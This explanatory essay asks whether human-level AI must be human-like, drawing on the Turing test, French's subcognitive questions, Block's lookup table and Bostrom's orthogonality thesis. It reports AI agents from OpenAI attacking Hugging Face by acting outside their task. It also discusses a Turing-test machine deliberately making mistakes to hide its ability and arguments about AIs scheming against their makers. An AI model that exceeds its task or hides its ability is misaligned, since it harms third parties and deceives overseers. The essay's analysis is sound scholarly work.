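# Must Human-Level AI Be Human-Like? Imitation, the Turing Test and the Traits of Artificial Minds

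## What the Turing test asks, and how human-level differs from human-like

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have long measured their machines against people. They ask either whether a machine can do what people do about as well, or whether it resembles a person closely enough to be taken for one. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether an AI that matches people in ability, or passes for a person in conversation, must also have recognisably human traits. A trait here is a lasting disposition that shows across situations, such as curiosity, caution or ambition. The answer matters for alignment, which is the degree to which an AI's goals and conduct are ones that its makers, or people generally, would endorse. Someone who expects a capable machine to have human traits can plan for familiar virtues and vices.

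The debate usually starts from a proposal by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he took up the question "Can machines think?" but declined to define its terms. He reasoned that if the meaning of "think" depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could settle the question. He found that absurd, so he replaced the question with a game.

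### The imitation game

The game begins with a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator can't see the other two, knows them only as X and Y, and must work out which is which by questioning them. Their answers arrive typed, ideally by teleprinter, so that their voices don't give them away. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. If asked about his hair, he may claim strands nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can say the same.

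Then a machine takes the man's place. Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before, so his original standard compares two error rates. Later in the paper a man plays the remaining human part, and most accounts since then have simplified the set-up to one person and one machine. "Turing test" now generally means a text conversation in which a judge must tell a machine from a person. Turing's terms "interrogator" for the judge and "witness" for the person or machine being judged are still in use.

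The interrogator may raise almost any subject but "cannot demand practical demonstrations", so a witness can brag about strength or beauty without having to prove it. Turing wanted to separate physical from intellectual capacities fairly sharply, and he saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (2024), describes two other versions of Turing's test, one from 1948 that consisted only of chess and one from 1952 in which each member of a jury questions a single hidden witness. Turing saw a problem with the jury version, because people who fear the embarrassment of being fooled may answer "machine" every time.

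Readers often treat a forecast later in the 1950 paper as part of the game. Turing believed that in about fifty years computers with about 10⁹ binary digits of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the witnesses correctly after five minutes. He therefore expected a win rate of at least 30 per cent, where the win rate is the share of three-party games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. Chance is 50 per cent.

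Those figures are Turing's prediction for the end of the century, not a pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats both the time limit and the percentage as adjustable, and Turing did not fix the length of the game or the number of rounds. Some later writers adopt the 70 per cent figure, others require the machine to beat chance, and a few return to the comparison with the man and the woman. The choice of standard can decide whether a machine passes. In 2014 a chatbot named Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges in a competition, and some people claimed it had passed, although the result was well short of chance. Turing thought an unrestricted game would be far harder than five minutes of questions. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, he put success with no questions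 barred "at least 100 years" away.

### What failing and passing prove

Turing concedes that the game may be unfair to machines. A man who tried to pass as a computer would give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. The objection is that a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking "but which is very different from what a man does". Turing calls this objection very strong and does not rebut it. He replies only that it need not trouble anyone if somebody does build a machine that plays the game well.

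Failing the test therefore proves little. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered doing well in the game sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses, on moral grounds, to lie or pretend. However intelligent it is, the interrogator can identify it by asking whether it is a machine.

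Turing also assumes that the machine's best strategy is to try to give the answers a man would naturally give. He grants that a strategy other than imitation might work better, but he doubts that this makes much difference and declines to investigate the theory of the game.

A sample dialogue in the paper illustrates what this can involve. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. The interrogator then asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about thirty seconds, the witness answers 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

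Fokker, in *The Chess Example in Turing's Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, traces the error to a missed carry in the hundreds place. The tens column comes to twelve, so a one should carry to the hundreds, where nine, seven and one make seventeen. The witness dropped the one and got sixteen. People who add on paper make this kind of mistake.

Turing does not identify this witness as a machine or comment on the sum. Fourteen pages later he comes close to explaining it, when he considers the objection that an interrogator could expose a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reads the wrong sum as a planted trick. On that reading, a machine that could add correctly in an instant has to wait half a minute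 and get the answer wrong. Passing can therefore require a machine to hide ability, and a good score reflects skill at disguise as well as skill at whatever the interrogator asks about.

Fokker reports another explanation for the same six digits, suggested by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The witness might be a machine that does arithmetic the way humans do and made a genuine mistake. An interrogator who sees only the transcript cannot tell that machine from the one that calculates perfectly and then deliberately gives a wrong answer.

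### Human-level and human-like

Hofstadter's machine and the deceptive one differ in a way that ordinary talk about "human-level AI" tends to obscure. A human-level system can do what people can do, about as well, by whatever means, while a human-like system resembles people. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, similarly distinguish thinking as well as humans do from thinking the way humans do, and call the two "logically independent".

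Turing's paper gives an example in each direction. He says it would be wrong to penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, which travels far faster than a runner without doing anything like running. He also proposes building a "child machine", a program that simulates a child's mind, which a teacher would then educate. Before that education, the machine would be organised roughly like a human mind but have almost none of an adult's abilities.

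Subasioglu and Subasioglu reserve "human-like" for inner processes. Most people use the word more loosely, and they can argue for a long time about whether an AI is "like us" before noticing that they mean different things. An AI can resemble people in what it says, in its dispositions (how it tends to act across many situations) or in its inner workings (how it produces its words and actions). Traits are dispositions, but the interrogator in a Turing test sees only what the system says.

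Everyday life has examples of each without the other two:

- **Talk.** A caller on hold hears a recorded voice apologise for the delay. The words are those of a considerate person, but the recording has no tendency to hurry or to make amends, and a sound file works nothing like a brain.
- **Dispositions.** Adaptive cruise control keeps a car well back from the one in front and slows in good time, as a cautious driver would. It does so in silence, by means of sensors and a control program. Its caution is thin, since it shows in only one kind of situation and a full trait would have to show in many.
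- **Inner workings.** A newborn baby has a human brain. It cannot talk, and it has as yet no ambition or prudence, nor most of the other dispositions by which people recognise an adult character.

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an immense table. It would talk like a person without doing any reasoning. Such a machine is logically possible but very probably impossible in practice. Turing and the mathematician Max Newman had already considered searches of this kind in the 1952 broadcast, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, and they reckoned that one might take "thousands of millions of years". Block's thought experiment shows that human-like talk does not logically guarantee human-like inner workings. It leaves open whether a machine that people could actually build could sustain such talk for hours, on any subject, without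 them.

### Two separate claims

These distinctions divide the original question into two claims about different groups of machines. The passing claim is that any machine that passes as human has human traits, and the human-level claim is that any human-level machine has them.

Let P be the set of systems that pass as human, L the set of human-level systems, and T the set of systems with human traits. The passing claim is P ⊆ T, and the human-level claim is L ⊆ T. Inferring either claim from the other requires a further premise that can't safely be assumed. The passing claim implies the human-level claim if every human-level system passes (L ⊆ P), and the human-level claim implies the passing claim if every system that passes is human-level (P ⊆ L).

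A machine that equals people in science, engineering and law, but always tells the truth about what it is, would never pass the Turing test. If it also lacked human traits, it would disprove the claim that human-level AI must be human-like, but not the claim that any machine that passes the test must be human-like, which covers only machines that pass.

The program Eugene Goostman posed as a thirteen-year-old boy with English as a second language. IEEE Spectrum reports the criticism that judges attributed its bad grammar and patchy knowledge to youth and naivety. A somewhat better program of the same sort might pass a short test while remaining far below human level. If it passed without having any human traits, the passing claim would be false for tests of that length, but the human-level claim would be unaffected.

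A system can be human-level without being able to pass as human, even though people can. People pass as human by being themselves, while a machine would have to pass as a different kind of thing. That is a separate skill, and Turing's man, who is very bad at imitating a computer, lacks it. A definition of human-level AI that required this skill would hold machines to a standard that people don't meet.

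Longer and freer questioning tests more abilities, so the harder the Turing test, the more plausible it is that anything that passes is close to human level, at least in the abilities that text can show. Passing a five-minute test isn't enough to support that conclusion.

### Language models and the three positions

Both claims cover every possible machine, however it was made, but the discussion is now mostly about language models. These models do well in short versions of Turing's game and owe their abilities to a particular kind of training.

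In pre-training, developers train a neural network, a very large array of adjustable numbers, to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuations more probable. The text includes textbooks, quarrels, love letters and novels, and to predict all of these well, the network must learn a good deal about how different sorts of people write. The pre-trained network can continue almost any passage in almost any voice. Post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions or an agent that carries out tasks. Developers train it further on examples of the conduct they want, then reinforce outputs that human raters or automatic checks score highly.

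Turing imagined something distantly similar for his child machine. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat whatever led up to it, and a punishment would make it less likely. He saw that rewards and punishments alone convey very little information, so the teacher would need another channel, such as a language. In the 1952 broadcast he suggested that human-like emotions might arise in such a machine as "a sort of by-product of genuine teaching".

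That suggestion anticipates one of the three positions in the current debate, that AI trained on human text becomes human-like by default. Its supporters hold that pre-training leaves a model able to simulate many human characters. According to the persona selection model, a theory of how this happens, post-training then selects one of these characters and refines it. A second, older view is that passing as human requires human traits, because nothing could keep up convincing human conversation under searching questions without the dispositions that normally produce it. The third view is that ability and character have no general link, so a machine could equal people at every task and share none of their traits.

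These positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone could consistently believe that any machine able to pass a Turing test with long, hostile questioning has human traits, that other equally capable machines could have none, and that current training methods happen to produce the human-like kind.

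## The view that passing as human takes human traits

The best argument that a machine could pass as human only by being like us comes from the psychologist Robert French, a critic of the Turing test. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) accepts that anything able to pass must be intelligent, but argues that nothing could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as people do.

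### Questions that draw on a human life

Before the test, French's interrogator polls ordinary people from the same culture as the witnesses, asking them to rate from 0 to 10 how plausible various made-up names sound. For example, they rate "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear, as the surname of a bank accountant in a W. C. Fields comedy, and as the surname of a glamorous film star. During the test she asks both witnesses the same questions and picks as the human the one whose answers are closer to the poll's averages.

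No dictionary contains "Flugly", so a machine can't look it up. French thinks people judge the name by associations they aren't aware of. It sounds like "snugly" and "cuddly", which suggest warmth. It also sounds like "ugly", but for a child's toy that word recalls the Ugly Duckling and becomes endearing, so the name suits a toy bear. For a film star, the name brings up different associations and is a terrible choice.

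Suppose the people polled rated the bear 8 on average, the accountant 7 and the film star 1. A witness who answers 9, 6 and 2 differs from these averages by a total of 3 points. A witness who cautiously answers 5 each time differs by 9, and the interrogator concludes that this witness is the machine. French proposes fifty to a hundred questions, so a single unusual taste hardly affects the result.

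French calls such questions subcognitive, because the answers reveal unconscious mental structure. They can use everyday words instead of invented ones, as in "Rate dry leaves as hiding places." No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but most people see the connection at once. French would rate them about 4 out of 10. He also suggests rating grand pianos as wheelbarrows, purses as weapons and banana splits as medicine. He argues that nobody could ban these questions as unfair, because there is no clear way to separate them from questions about jokes, poetry and analogies, which depend on the same associations. A test without any of these would be left with factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

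On this view, passing as human also takes a humanlike body. French imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have a very different experience of crawling, cycling, wearing long trousers and getting down a crowded hallway. Its associations would differ from ours, so enough questions would expose it. French (2000) later concluded that only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of us could pass.

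French uses a parable to explain what is wrong with such a test. On a Nordic island where seagulls are the only flying animals, two philosophers disagree about what flying is, so they devise a Seagull Test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other a machine, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail, but so do helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds, because the test is really for flying like a Nordic seagull. French thinks Turing's test is similarly limited to thinking the way people of a particular culture do.

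His argument therefore supports the passing claim and counts against the human-level claim. He believes any intelligence needs some web of unconscious associations but sees no reason why it should be the same as ours.

Having human associations is different from having human traits, however. The being with eyes on its knees would fail the test, but its anatomy wouldn't stop it from being as curious, cautious or ambitious as anyone else. To conclude from French's argument that passing takes human traits, one has to assume that only a human life, which would normally bring human traits with it, can produce human associations. His critics attacked that assumption.

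### Learning the associations from text

People write about their lives, and their associations leave traces in what they write. The computer scientist Peter Turney (2001) replied to French in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, where he tried to recover those traces with a simple program. It queried a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how often words appeared near one another. For the film star, it counted the pages that mentioned "glamorous" and had a capitalised word starting with "Flu" within ten words of "actress", then divided that count by the number of pages containing both "actress" and "glamorous". Turney scaled the resulting ratios linearly so that the lowest became 1 and the highest 10.

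| "Flugly" as a name for | Matching pages | Pages searched | Share | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a glamorous actress | 1 | 12,216 | 0.00008 | 1 |
| an accountant in a film | 4 | 21,682 | 0.00018 | 2 |
| a teddy bear | 421 | 508,833 | 0.00083 | 10 |

The order matches French's intuitions, though 2 is a low rating for the accountant's name, which French considers good. With the same method, radios scored 4 as musical instruments, close to French's guess of 3 or 4.

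The evidence behind these ratings was thin. Turney reports that the only match for the actress came from a page about a milk advertising campaign, where the word starting with "Flu" was "Fluid". French and Labiouse (2001) pointed out in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* that the program would have given "Fluviana", a plausible name for a star, exactly the same score as "Flugly", because the search left out the letters after "Flu". They also tried the program on new questions. A group of 26 students thought lawyers were most like slimeballs, bastards, dogs and sharks, but the program gave slimeballs its lowest rating. It also rated "John" the best name for both a father and a mother. People who write "father" tend to write "mother" nearby, so a program that only counts neighbouring words can't tell them apart.

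A better program could correct these faults, but French and Labiouse had another reply that applies to any program. Their interrogator follows AI research, so she tries her questions on the best available program beforehand and keeps only those it doesn't answer as people do, which means the machine is safe from detection only if she has no questions left.

French later softened his position. In *Dusting off the Turing test* (2012), he imagines recordings of everything that millions of people have seen, heard, said and read, and suggests that a machine might use them to build a network of associations similar enough to a person's to pass. Such a machine would not have lived a human life, but it would still resemble people in the inner structure that French's questions test. So if Turney's approach works, it refutes the claim that a machine must live as we do, but not the claim that it must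 share our associations.

Researchers have not yet settled whether language models have learned these associations. In *Pseudowords as probes*, Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026) gave five models released in 2024 and 2025 a test similar to French's game. Sixty Italian speakers saw a real word, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism), beside two invented ones, "enfi" and "mavinchi", and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning. The models agreed with individual participants between 48.5 and 58.8 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 50 per cent. Only one result in ten was reliably above chance, and it no longer was when the researchers kept only the items that every model had answered properly. Telling the models to answer as young native speakers made no significant difference.

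The participants often disagreed with one another. They split about 71 to 29 on an item with the average amount of disagreement, so even a perfect guesser of majority opinion would have agreed with individuals only around 70 per cent of the time. fastText, a much simpler program that learns from text and represents a word by its overlapping strings of letters, scored 66.3 per cent. It had an advantage because the psychologists who designed the items had used it to choose them. Even so, its score suggests that Turney was right about how much information text contains. The language models' scores suggest that French and Labiouse were also right, since a prepared interrogator could have used these questions to expose those models.

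Chen and colleagues suggest that language models may struggle because of how they divide words. GPT-4o cuts the invented word "silargloipe" into "sil", "arg", "lo" and "ipe", and none of these pieces gives an Italian reader a clue to its meaning. If so, the models fail because of a detail of text processing, not because they lack bodies. The models did somewhat better when the options were real words and only the target was invented, with agreement as high as 59.7 per cent.

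Other studies find more likeness between language models and people. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, trained a small network to predict, from the representations inside BERT, an older language model, how strongly people connect a word with each of eleven senses and parts of the body. They then asked 281 students which nonsense words suggested each sense or body part. The predictions tracked the students' choices for six of the eleven, including hearing, sight and taste, and most closely for inner bodily sensation (a correlation of 0.73). For smell and touch they found no significant correlation. In *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025), people and language models could both guess the meanings of words that a model had made up, and their results correlated. But a larger model isn't always closer to people. *Do Language Models Associate Sound with Meaning?*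 (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash departed further from human judgements of how words sound than a smaller model did.

The evidence on odd uses of objects is older. Most people can see that a map will fan a fire and a rock won't. *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence* (2022) describes work by Arthur Glenberg and Cameron Jones in which three language models struggled to distinguish sentences about possible uses from sentences about impossible ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports that GPT-3, the most capable of the three, ranked possible uses above impossible ones on average, but not well enough to account fully for people's judgements. GPT-3 is a poor guide to the models of 2026, and nobody seems to have published a test of the newest ones on French's own questions.

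Interrogators in actual Turing tests ask about embodied life. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) lists "what does warmth feel like?" among the kinds of question they ask. A machine can answer this far more easily than it can match French's ratings, because countless people have written about warmth and almost any fluent reply will do. French's method needs a poll, many ratings and an interrogator who knows what machines can already answer, so it gives little reason to expect that a casual questioner would catch a machine.

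### Passing as an average person

Because French's interrogator compares each witness with an average, an eccentric human might do worse than a bland machine. *Normality and the Turing Test* (Kabbach, 2025) argues that this is true of Turing tests in general, and that a witness succeeds by showing normal rather than exceptional intelligence. The deliberate mistakes that Turing expected of a machine would therefore have to be ones that people commonly make. The paper's example is spelling. English speakers accept perfect spelling as an ideal but never quite achieve it, so a witness who never makes a spelling mistake looks odd, and so does one who misspells words that nobody else gets wrong.

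Developers have little reason to build such a machine, since few customers want one that makes mistakes. Kabbach calls what they do build "artificial smartness" and thinks models like ChatGPT are unlikely to pass. He grants that developers could train them to make normal mistakes, though finding out which mistakes are normal would be a serious scientific project. His forecast looks doubtful, since language models already do well in short imitation games. His account of how a witness wins is more useful. It weakens the link between passing and having human traits, because a reckless or wildly inventive person has many human traits and could still lose. Kabbach notes that human witnesses also put on an act, behaving as they think a normal person ought to.

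A machine can also match a group's average without matching its members. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, had a language model impersonate each of more than 500 physicists and philosophers who had taken a survey on whether science describes reality. On average, the impersonated views differed from the real ones by only a few per cent, but the impersonated views fitted together better than real people's do. An interrogator might notice this difference by checking a witness's opinions against each other, but would miss it by comparing only averages.

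### Showing a trait and having it

Even if a machine keeps passing as human and comes across as cautious, curious and a little vain, that doesn't settle whether it has those traits, as Ned Block's lookup-table machine shows.

In Block's thought experiment, programmers write out in advance all the sensible conversations that would fit into the test and store them in a table. Each time the interrogator types a message, the machine looks up the whole conversation so far and prints the reply stored for it. The replies are always to the point and may be witty or anxious, but any wit belongs to the people who wrote them.

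The table would be absurdly large. Suppose the interrogator sends four messages of 20 words each, drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 words. That makes 80 words with 1,000 possibilities for each, so the number of possible inputs is

1,000⁸⁰ = 10²⁴⁰.

Most possible inputs in a conversation of four short messages are gibberish, but even if only ten words could sensibly come next at each point, 10⁸⁰ inputs would remain. The observable universe contains about that many atoms, so storing one reply on each atom would use them all.

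Block's example still refutes the idea that passing logically guarantees thought or character, because a logical guarantee must hold for every conceivable machine, including those too big to build.

The best reply is to give up the logical guarantee and talk only about machines that somebody could build. No such machine can store all its replies, so it has to work most of them out using regularities in language and in the world people talk about. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a language model as a giant table. It doesn't show that the machine has human traits, though, because the limit on storage rules out only one way of producing the replies. The machine could still work out what a person would say without sharing that person's traits, as a novelist can do when writing a coward's lines.

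Block's table has the traits it displays, but only within a conversation. A trait is a disposition, and the table is disposed to give timid replies. However, a timid person also avoids ladders, double-checks the locks and puts off difficult phone calls, while the table only answers messages.

### Machines built to show the signs

Even if displaying a trait doesn't prove that a machine has it, the display may still be evidence. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* (2024), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeremy Pober argue that the strength of this evidence depends on where the machine came from. If an alien steps out of a spaceship and greets you, you may reasonably assume that it is conscious. If a social robot rolls off a factory floor and gives the same greeting, you may reasonably doubt that it is. Engineers modelled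 the robot on people to get a certain reaction from an audience, and that history, which the alien lacks, explains the greeting whether or not the robot has any experience.

The reasoning about consciousness also applies to traits. A sign is good evidence for a trait if it is much more likely when the trait is present than when it is absent. Suppose friendly creatures greet strangers warmly 90 per cent of the time and unfriendly ones 10 per cent. A warm greeting then multiplies the odds of friendliness by nine. Now suppose a factory scraps every robot that fails to greet people warmly. Every robot that leaves the factory greets people warmly, whether or not it is friendly, so the greeting doesn't change the odds of friendliness. Similarly, passing a Turing test is weak evidence of human traits in a machine that developers have tuned to pass it.

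Schwitzgebel and Pober defend doubt only as a starting point, and they concede that effective mimicry might sometimes require the real thing. It clearly does in chess, since a machine that can pretend to play against any opponent has to play the game. *Dusting off the Turing test* observes that no one would say simulated chess isn't chess. Traits fall somewhere between chess and feelings. If a machine acted cautiously in everything it did, watched or unwatched, it would be cautious, because caution is a disposition to act that way. Whether it ever felt afraid would remain an open question. The mimicry argument therefore gives less reason to doubt that a machine has a disposition than to doubt that it is conscious. The argument also weakens as observers check more kinds of situation, though they check very few in a typed conversation.

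The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *The flawed Turing test* that passing the test is less impressive if a machine was prepared for it. He imagines a school inspector who asks some pupils about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart, and gets superb answers. The inspector then learns that the head teacher had expected those questions and that the pupils have studied nothing else for three years. Armstrong would be impressed if a program designed to track rats across a city unexpectedly passed the Turing test. But nearly everyone in AI knows about the test, so he expects the first machines that pass it to be good at chatting and little else. The longer and more intricate the test, the more confident he would be in a machine that passed it.

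One reply to Armstrong is that Turing had already dealt with cramming. The interrogator may ask about anything, so there is no syllabus to study, and a human witness taking the test at the same time sets the standard. This reply is strong against a narrow program with a stock of prepared lines. It is weaker against a language model, because pre-training covers nearly every subject that people write about, and a typed conversation stays within that material. But developers also train these models to write software and do other tasks, so unlike the inspector's pupils, they aren't prepared only for a test. If a model double-checks a risky step during a job that nobody set up as a test of character, that is better evidence of caution than anything it says about itself to an interrogator.

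## The view that human-level ability needs no human likeness

The claim that human-level AI must be human-like is false if even one human-level machine without human traits is possible, whether or not anyone ever builds it. Philosophers and AI researchers have looked for a possible machine of this kind by asking how much minds can vary.

### The space of possible minds

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the computer scientist Aaron Sloman called for more systematic thinking about what minds could be like, drawing on research into animals and computers as well as people. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote. The science writer Philip Ball (2022) describes the paper, and later writers still use the phrase "space of possible minds" from its title. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2018) includes the minds that have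 evolved on Earth, those of any extraterrestrials, minds that could have evolved but never did, and every AI that people might build.

Human minds would take up very little of the space of possible minds. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) compares the political thinker Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem vastly different to us only because we judge them against other people. Their brains had the same layered cortex, types of neuron and chemical messengers. People also share emotions and senses, which *Mind design space* attributes to the pressures their ancestors faced.

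Bostrom thinks an AI could be less like us than a space alien would be. The alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be surprising if it cared about food, injury or its offspring. An AI has no evolved ancestors and needn't care about any of these. Bostrom imagines one whose only basic goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warns against generalising about minds because so many different minds are possible. Even counting only minds whose design fits into a trillion bits, there are up to 2^(10¹²) designs. A claim about all minds therefore has that many chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true.

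However, the size of the space of possible minds doesn't by itself show that any of them are intelligent without human traits. There are infinitely many even numbers greater than 2, and none of them is prime. Similarly, if something about intelligence required human traits, every intelligent mind would have them, however many possible minds there were. The argument also requires a reason to think that intelligence is possible without human traits.

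### Any goal with any level of intelligence

Bostrom offers a reason in what he calls the orthogonality thesis. He thinks an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any ultimate goal, so the two can vary independently, like positions along the orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph.

He defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve goals. He then observes that this skill can serve any goal. A route planner uses the same calculation to find the quickest way to a hospital or to a casino. His last premise is that becoming more intelligent doesn't force an agent to adopt particular goals.

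That premise is the easiest to dispute, because a very intelligent being might discover moral truths, and perhaps nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without wanting to act on it. Bostrom first answers with David Hume's view that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. But Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs do motivate, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or an agent could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever it takes to grasp moral truths. Such an agent might not count as fully rational, but it could still do everything that planning and prediction allow.

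Bostrom adds some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated motives, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Neither exception supports the view that human-level AI must be human-like.

The thesis is about final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake, which are not quite the same as traits. Bostrom concludes that nobody should assume a superintelligent machine would value scientific curiosity, humility or concern for others. But most cautious people are cautious because they have other things to protect, not because they value caution for its own sake. A machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi might be cautious for a similar reason, so a strange final goal doesn't guarantee a strange character.

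*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis separates intelligence from values too sharply. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. Echolocation, for example, helps an animal avoid obstacles. Something similar may be true of trained machines, since a network learns whatever improves its score. The machine's abilities would then reflect what its developers chose to score, which needn't match what people care about. The objection makes it seem less likely that a brilliant mind would have an arbitrary goal, but it doesn't show that such a mind must have human goals.

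### From possible to likely

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent machine some arbitrary goal might not be easy in practice. A claim about logical possibility is enough to answer someone who says that human-level AI *must* be human-like, but not to estimate how likely the first human-level machines are to be human-like.

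People often argue that an AI will probably not be human-like because human-like minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. *Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the usual reasoning, which is that if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and nothing gives a strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that nothing favours the Ys. 26 letters and a space can form 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, lines of a hundred characters, and nearly all are gibberish. Yet nearly every line in a library makes sense, because writers don't choose letters at random, and developers don't choose minds at random either. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) rejects the same kind of counting argument for the prediction that AIs will scheme against their makers.

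Bostrom thinks that in practice it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating pi, than one with human-like values and dispositions. That is plausible if programmers write the goal in code, since "calculate pi" is far shorter than a description of what people value. It is much less obvious for a network that learns from human writing, because nobody writes the goal down and the writing reflects people's values throughout.

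Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares go further than Bostrom's thesis. According to their critics in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they predict that AI trained by methods like today's will be fundamentally alien, with preferences very different from ours. The critics object that the two rely on an analogy with evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. The prediction has to rest on facts about training, because the range of possible minds is the same whichever training method developers use.

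### Learning without human examples

Go-playing programs show that a machine can surpass people without copying them. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board and try to surround territory. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of games between people. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave its successor, AlphaGo Zero, the rules but no human games (*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017).

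AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, beginning with random moves. At each turn, a neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search program used these suggestions to look further ahead. The search usually found better moves than the network had first suggested, so the researchers trained the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict each game's winner. The improved network then guided the search in the next games. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

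Silver and colleagues also trained a similar network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted them more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero became the stronger player within a day of training. At least in this case, playing more like people did not mean playing better. AlphaGo Zero still rediscovered some standard sequences that human players had worked out over centuries, presumably because they are good moves for any player.

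Go is unusually well suited to learning without human examples. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a computer can play millions of games and know who won each one. A computer can't practise running a real hospital ward millions of times in three days, and no fixed rule determines whether someone has raised a child well. AlphaGo Zero can also only play Go. It shows that a machine can surpass people at a difficult intellectual task without human examples, but not that general ability can arise in the same way.

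Another difficulty for this view is that much of what people can do involves other people, as when they teach, negotiate or comfort someone. English is a set of human conventions, and two machines that started from nothing and talked only to each other would have no reason to develop it. A human-level machine would therefore need to learn a great deal about people, though knowing how human traits work is not the same as having them.

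### An uneven profile

Current language models are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, and their strengths and weaknesses don't match any person's. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version, as QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). A mathematician who could solve nearly all the FrontierMath problems but had that much trouble with ARC-AGI-3 would be very unusual.

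The contrast depends partly on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. The foundation obtained the 62.7 per cent with the standard harness it uses to compare models fairly. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that included OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Some of the weakness therefore seems to lie in how a model keeps track of a long task and may not be a lasting gap in its reasoning. Scores have also risen fast, from a best of about half a per cent when the test came out in March 2026.

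Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the intelligence produced by current methods is "not directly comparable to human intelligence". Researchers grow an AI more than they design it, by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. The result "can simulate facets of human behavior", but nobody can fully describe how it works. He adds that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous without matching people at everything, as long as it surpasses them at enough things.

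Because the process is so different from the one that produced human minds, Pachocki warns against assuming that an AI follows human principles by default or applies them to new situations as a person would. He mentions the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions outside their task and against the spirit of what they had been taught. A human employee who refused to manipulate people would probably have refused to do some of those other things too.

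Pachocki uses "alien" in his title and once near the end, without defining it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, take him to mean an AI's origin and its mixture of abilities. They note that other writers use the word for strange goals or for ideas that people were unlikely to think of, while they use it themselves for concepts that people can't grasp at all. An AI could be alien in one of these respects and familiar in another, so a strange mixture of abilities is poor evidence that its character is strange too.

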